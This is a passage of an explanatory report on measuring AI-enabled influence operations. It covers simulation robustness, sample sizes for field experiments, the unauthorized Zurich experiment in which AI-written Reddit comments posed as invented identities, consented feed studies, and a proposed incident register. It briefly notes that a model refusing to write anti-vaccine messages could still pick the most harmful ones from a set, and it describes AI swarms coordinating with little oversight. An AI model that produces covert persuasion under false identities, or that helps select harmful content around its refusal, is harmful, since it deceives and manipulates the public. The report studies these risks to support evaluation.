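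Small choices in setting up a simulation can affect its results more than the thing under study. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had GPT-5.2 play the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Changing the layout of the player's description, but not the content, shifted cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another model's cooperation by 1 point. They ran every condition 30 times, so too few runs don't explain the gap. Anyone who tried only one layout would have got consistent results and had no reason to doubt them.

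Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need stronger checks. Modest checks are enough when a simulation is used to suggest a hypothesis, but if it is used to inform policy, its results have to hold under changes of prompt, model, memory and network. By that standard, IO Factory can suggest hypotheses about campaigns but can't yet support a decision to release or withhold a model.

The choice of judge could change a campaign's lift enormously. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply that GLM-4.7 accepted only about a third of the ChangeMyView replies as persuasive, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 80%. Olejnik and colleagues propose calibrating the judge against human annotations, but if the annotators rate persuasiveness, the judge will have the same weakness as other such ratings. It would be better to show a sample of the simulated posts to volunteers, measure how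 much their opinions change, and set the update rate to match.

### Why field experiments are rare

In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which people encounter the material in ordinary life and later compare their opinions with those of people who weren't chosen. This avoids simulated people, but the effects are so small that detecting them requires a huge number of participants.

Suppose half the public supports the pipeline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d at the usual significance threshold, each group needs about

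n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²

people. For a shift of 2 percentage points, d is 0.02 and n is 9,800. For a shift of 0.2 points, n is 980,000. An effect a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many people, because d is squared.

| Design | People per group |
|---|---|
| 2-point shift | 9,800 |
| 0.2-point shift | 980,000 |
| 0.2-point shift, but only half of the treated group sees the material | 3,920,000 |
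| 0.2-point shift, with an earlier survey of the same people | 353,000 |

The third row assumes that the shift occurs only among those who see the material, which halves the average shift and quadruples the required sample. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.8 between people's answers before and after. With that correlation, a preliminary survey greatly reduces the required sample, but 706,000 people is still a very large panel.

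Comparing two models is harder than comparing one model with a control group. In the earlier example, one article moved *Courier* readers by 0.03 points on a 100-point scale and the other by 0.02. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting that difference from one exposure would take 98 million people per group, more than any plausible field experiment could include. Researchers could expose each person more times, but they would then measure the effect of heavy, repeated exposure.

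A large platform has enough users for a field experiment, but it would have to deliberately let covert propaganda through and survey people about it. Outside researchers can't easily run one instead because, as Li and colleagues note, platforms increasingly restrict collaboration and access to data.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* describes how researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025 without asking the platform or its users. They used dozens of accounts and tried to measure whether the replies changed people's minds. A human reviewed the comments before they went up.

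The accounts posted more than a thousand comments. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, their invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The main objection was that nobody on the forum had consented. The forum's rules also ban undisclosed AI use and automated accounts. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* quotes the moderators, who called the project "psychological manipulation", and Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, who called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and made formal legal demands. The researchers answered that the project had ethics approval, explored the threat from persuasive AI, and had benefits that outweighed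 the risks.

The university's oversight was weak. Its ethics committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but a spokesperson said the committee's decisions were not legally binding (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the university stood by its approval and that the principal investigator received a warning. The university told The Washington Post (2025) that the experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce polarization.

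The researchers' concern about realism was reasonable, because people who know that some accounts are bots will read every comment differently. But that argument would justify almost any deception, and it is weakest for the false identities, because someone who confides in a fellow survivor of assault has a strong interest in knowing whether that survivor is real.

The experiment also gives no estimate of persuasion, because the researchers decided not to publish their results. A forum that may contain undisclosed bots is a less trustworthy source of data for others who study persuasion there.

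### Experiments with consent

Researchers can change the real feeds of people who consent. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants installed a browser extension that reordered their "For You" feed on X. Each time the feed loaded, the extension received a batch of 35 posts, including five adverts, and sent them to a server. The server identified the political posts, reordered the feed according to the participant's group and returned it. Short surveys inside the feed asked participants to rate their feelings from 0 to 100.

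An evaluator could adapt this to propaganda. Participants would agree that researchers might place some posts in their feed for a few weeks, and would learn afterwards which ones. If one group saw posts by human writers and another saw posts by a model, the difference in outcomes between the groups would estimate ē_model − ē_alt among people who are free to scroll past. Because the extension inserts the posts, the experiment would not show whether they could have reached the feed without it.

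Removing posts would raise fewer ethical problems than adding them. Once a monitoring group had identified an active operation, an extension could hide the operation's posts from a random half of the participants. The experiment would not expose anyone to additional propaganda. But few participants would have such posts in their feeds, so researchers would need to recruit within the communities that the operation targets.

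Data donation is a cheaper method, in which participants download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers, who also survey the participants at intervals. When a company later names an operation's accounts, the researchers can look up which participants encountered them and whether those people's opinions changed. Donated data could also show which posts people opened, if the platform records that, whereas Eady and colleagues couldn't see this. But, as in the Twitter studies, researchers don't assign exposure at random.

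All these designs depend on volunteers. Li and colleagues list recruiting consenting users among the obstacles to browser-extension studies, along with technical skill, infrastructure and development costs. People willing to let a university rearrange their feed may be more trusting, or more interested in politics, than the residents the *Courier* wants to reach.

### A register of scores and incidents

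A register would work in the opposite direction, from past operations back to the scores. Each operation would have one entry with five fields.

| Field | What it records | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and dates of use | The developer |
| Tasks | Drafting, translation, account management, reports and so on | The developer, from its logs |
| Earlier scores | Compliance, ratings and measured persuasion from before the operation | Evaluators |
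| Open-weight alternative | Whether a model available at the time could do the same tasks | Independent testers |
| Impact | Breakout Scale category, with views and relationships where known | Monitoring groups |

The exact model version matters because a product name such as ChatGPT covers many models with different scores. The scores should date from before the operation, since a developer may retrain a model after discovering the misuse. Adding relationships to the impact field would cover operations that don't seek a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* suggests that broader measures of this kind could also help assess uplift.

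With enough entries, researchers could test whether operations that used higher-scoring models had more impact. They would use a rank correlation, which compares orderings, because Breakout categories are only ranks. They could calculate it separately for each kind of score and each task. For example, a compliance rate might predict the reach of operations that used AI to write comments but not the reach of those that used it for paperwork.

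The main obstacle is that there are too few cases. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 85 operations. OpenAI's comparison covered 30 operations over two and a half years, which is enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or higher. At that pace, collecting 85 would take seven years, and the earliest cases would by then involve long-obsolete models.

Missed operations could also create a correlation where none exists. The next table uses invented figures in which a model's score is unrelated to an operation's reach. Investigators catch clumsy operations more easily, and they also notice those that spread widely.

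| Model's score | Reach | Operations | Share detected | Entries in the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Narrow | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Low | Wide | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| High | Narrow | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| High | Wide | 100 | 50% | 50 |

In the register, 60% of the operations with low-scoring models reached a wide audience, compared with 83% of those with high-scoring models. The correlation is 0.24, and it arises entirely because the register omits the 90 unnoticed operations that used a high-scoring model and reached hardly anyone. Other detection rates would produce a negative correlation or hide a real one.

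A narrow range of outcomes pushes the measured correlation towards zero. If the true correlation is 0.5 but the impact ratings in the register are only half as spread out as those of all operations, the measured correlation will be about 0.28. A register based on OpenAI's first report, which had no operations above Category 2, could have had this problem. The models' scores can also fall in a narrow range, because most of one company's users have the same few models at any given time, and an operator whom the model refused outright leaves no AI-written campaign to rate. A register therefore needs entries from several developers, and from investigators who can identify open-weight models.

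Even if researchers detected every operation, the operators would still differ. A state agency with money and contacts may choose the best model and also reach the most people. Comparing operations of similar size and purpose would help, but it would split the few known cases into even smaller groups.

The field on open-weight alternatives could be useful long before the correlations are. Developers already hold the banned users' requests, so an independent tester could run them through an open-weight model from that time. Editors who didn't know which model wrote which answer could then judge whether the open-weight answers would have served the operator equally well. If they judged that this was true in 27 of 30 operations, the commercial model probably added little in those 27, however far the content spread. The test would not measure conveniences such as speed and a familiar interface.

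### Who would keep the register

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in January by 22 researchers, is about groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, coordinate and adapt with little human oversight. The researchers call for an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, non-governmental organizations and multilateral institutions that would standardize evidence and speed up the response to operations. Such a network could also match laboratory scores to real incidents.

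The observatory would collect narrowly defined, privacy-preserving data and let approved researchers analyse it. Journalists, civil society groups and whistleblowers would also contribute reports. For severe cross-border incidents, an impartial body would assess the claims and publish verified incident reports, which national regulators could use as evidence when imposing their own penalties.

The article also proposes that leading AI companies submit their models to standardized persuasion "stress-tests", but it doesn't suggest connecting these tests to the observatory. Connecting them would require little more than a shared list of model versions and would produce most of the register described above.

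Whistleblowers and journalists could reduce the bias from missed operations, because they sometimes learn of campaigns that no platform has caught. Wider geographic coverage would also help. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, recommends regional mechanisms for monitoring influence operations in Africa. It warns that states can organize such campaigns themselves, so an observatory that relies on governments for its data may learn little about domestic ones. Schroeder and colleagues also note that domestic political elites are often prolific sources of misleading information and may not want to restrain a tool that helps them.

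They are more optimistic about simulation, and several of them went on to help build IO Factory. Their article suggests that simulation "may be the only reliable window" into how swarms behave, since defenders can't see the agents' decisions. Simulation may well be the only way to study tactics that nobody has used yet, but the studies that compare simulated people with real ones give little reason to call it reliable.

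### What each design can observe

| | Simulation | Field experiment with consent | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps observed | Placement to opinion change, all simulated | Exposure and opinion change, sometimes behaviour | Production tasks, placement and spread |
| Cost | Mostly computing, so extra runs are cheap | High, with thousands of participants or more | Low per case, but companies must share records |
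| Ethical risk | Operators could use it to rehearse | Participants may come to believe propaganda | Leaks of private data or detection methods |
| Main source of error | Assumptions about how people respond | Effects too small to detect, and unusual volunteers | Missed operations and differences between operators |

Rehearsal is a plausible risk. Ashokkumar's team tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media content most likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such messages could still help someone choose the most harmful ones from an existing set.

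Of these designs, only simulation can help a developer choose between two models before release. Its results would be more credible if its inputs were based on measurements. A field experiment with 20,000 people can't distinguish between two good models, but it could show whether heavy exposure to propaganda moves opinion by 2 points or by much less, which would set an upper limit on IO Factory's update rate. Register entries could supply realistic numbers of accounts, followers and views to replace the ratio of one operator for every ten civilians. With those figures, many simulated campaigns would probably reach hardly anyone, as happened with the campaign against Takaichi.
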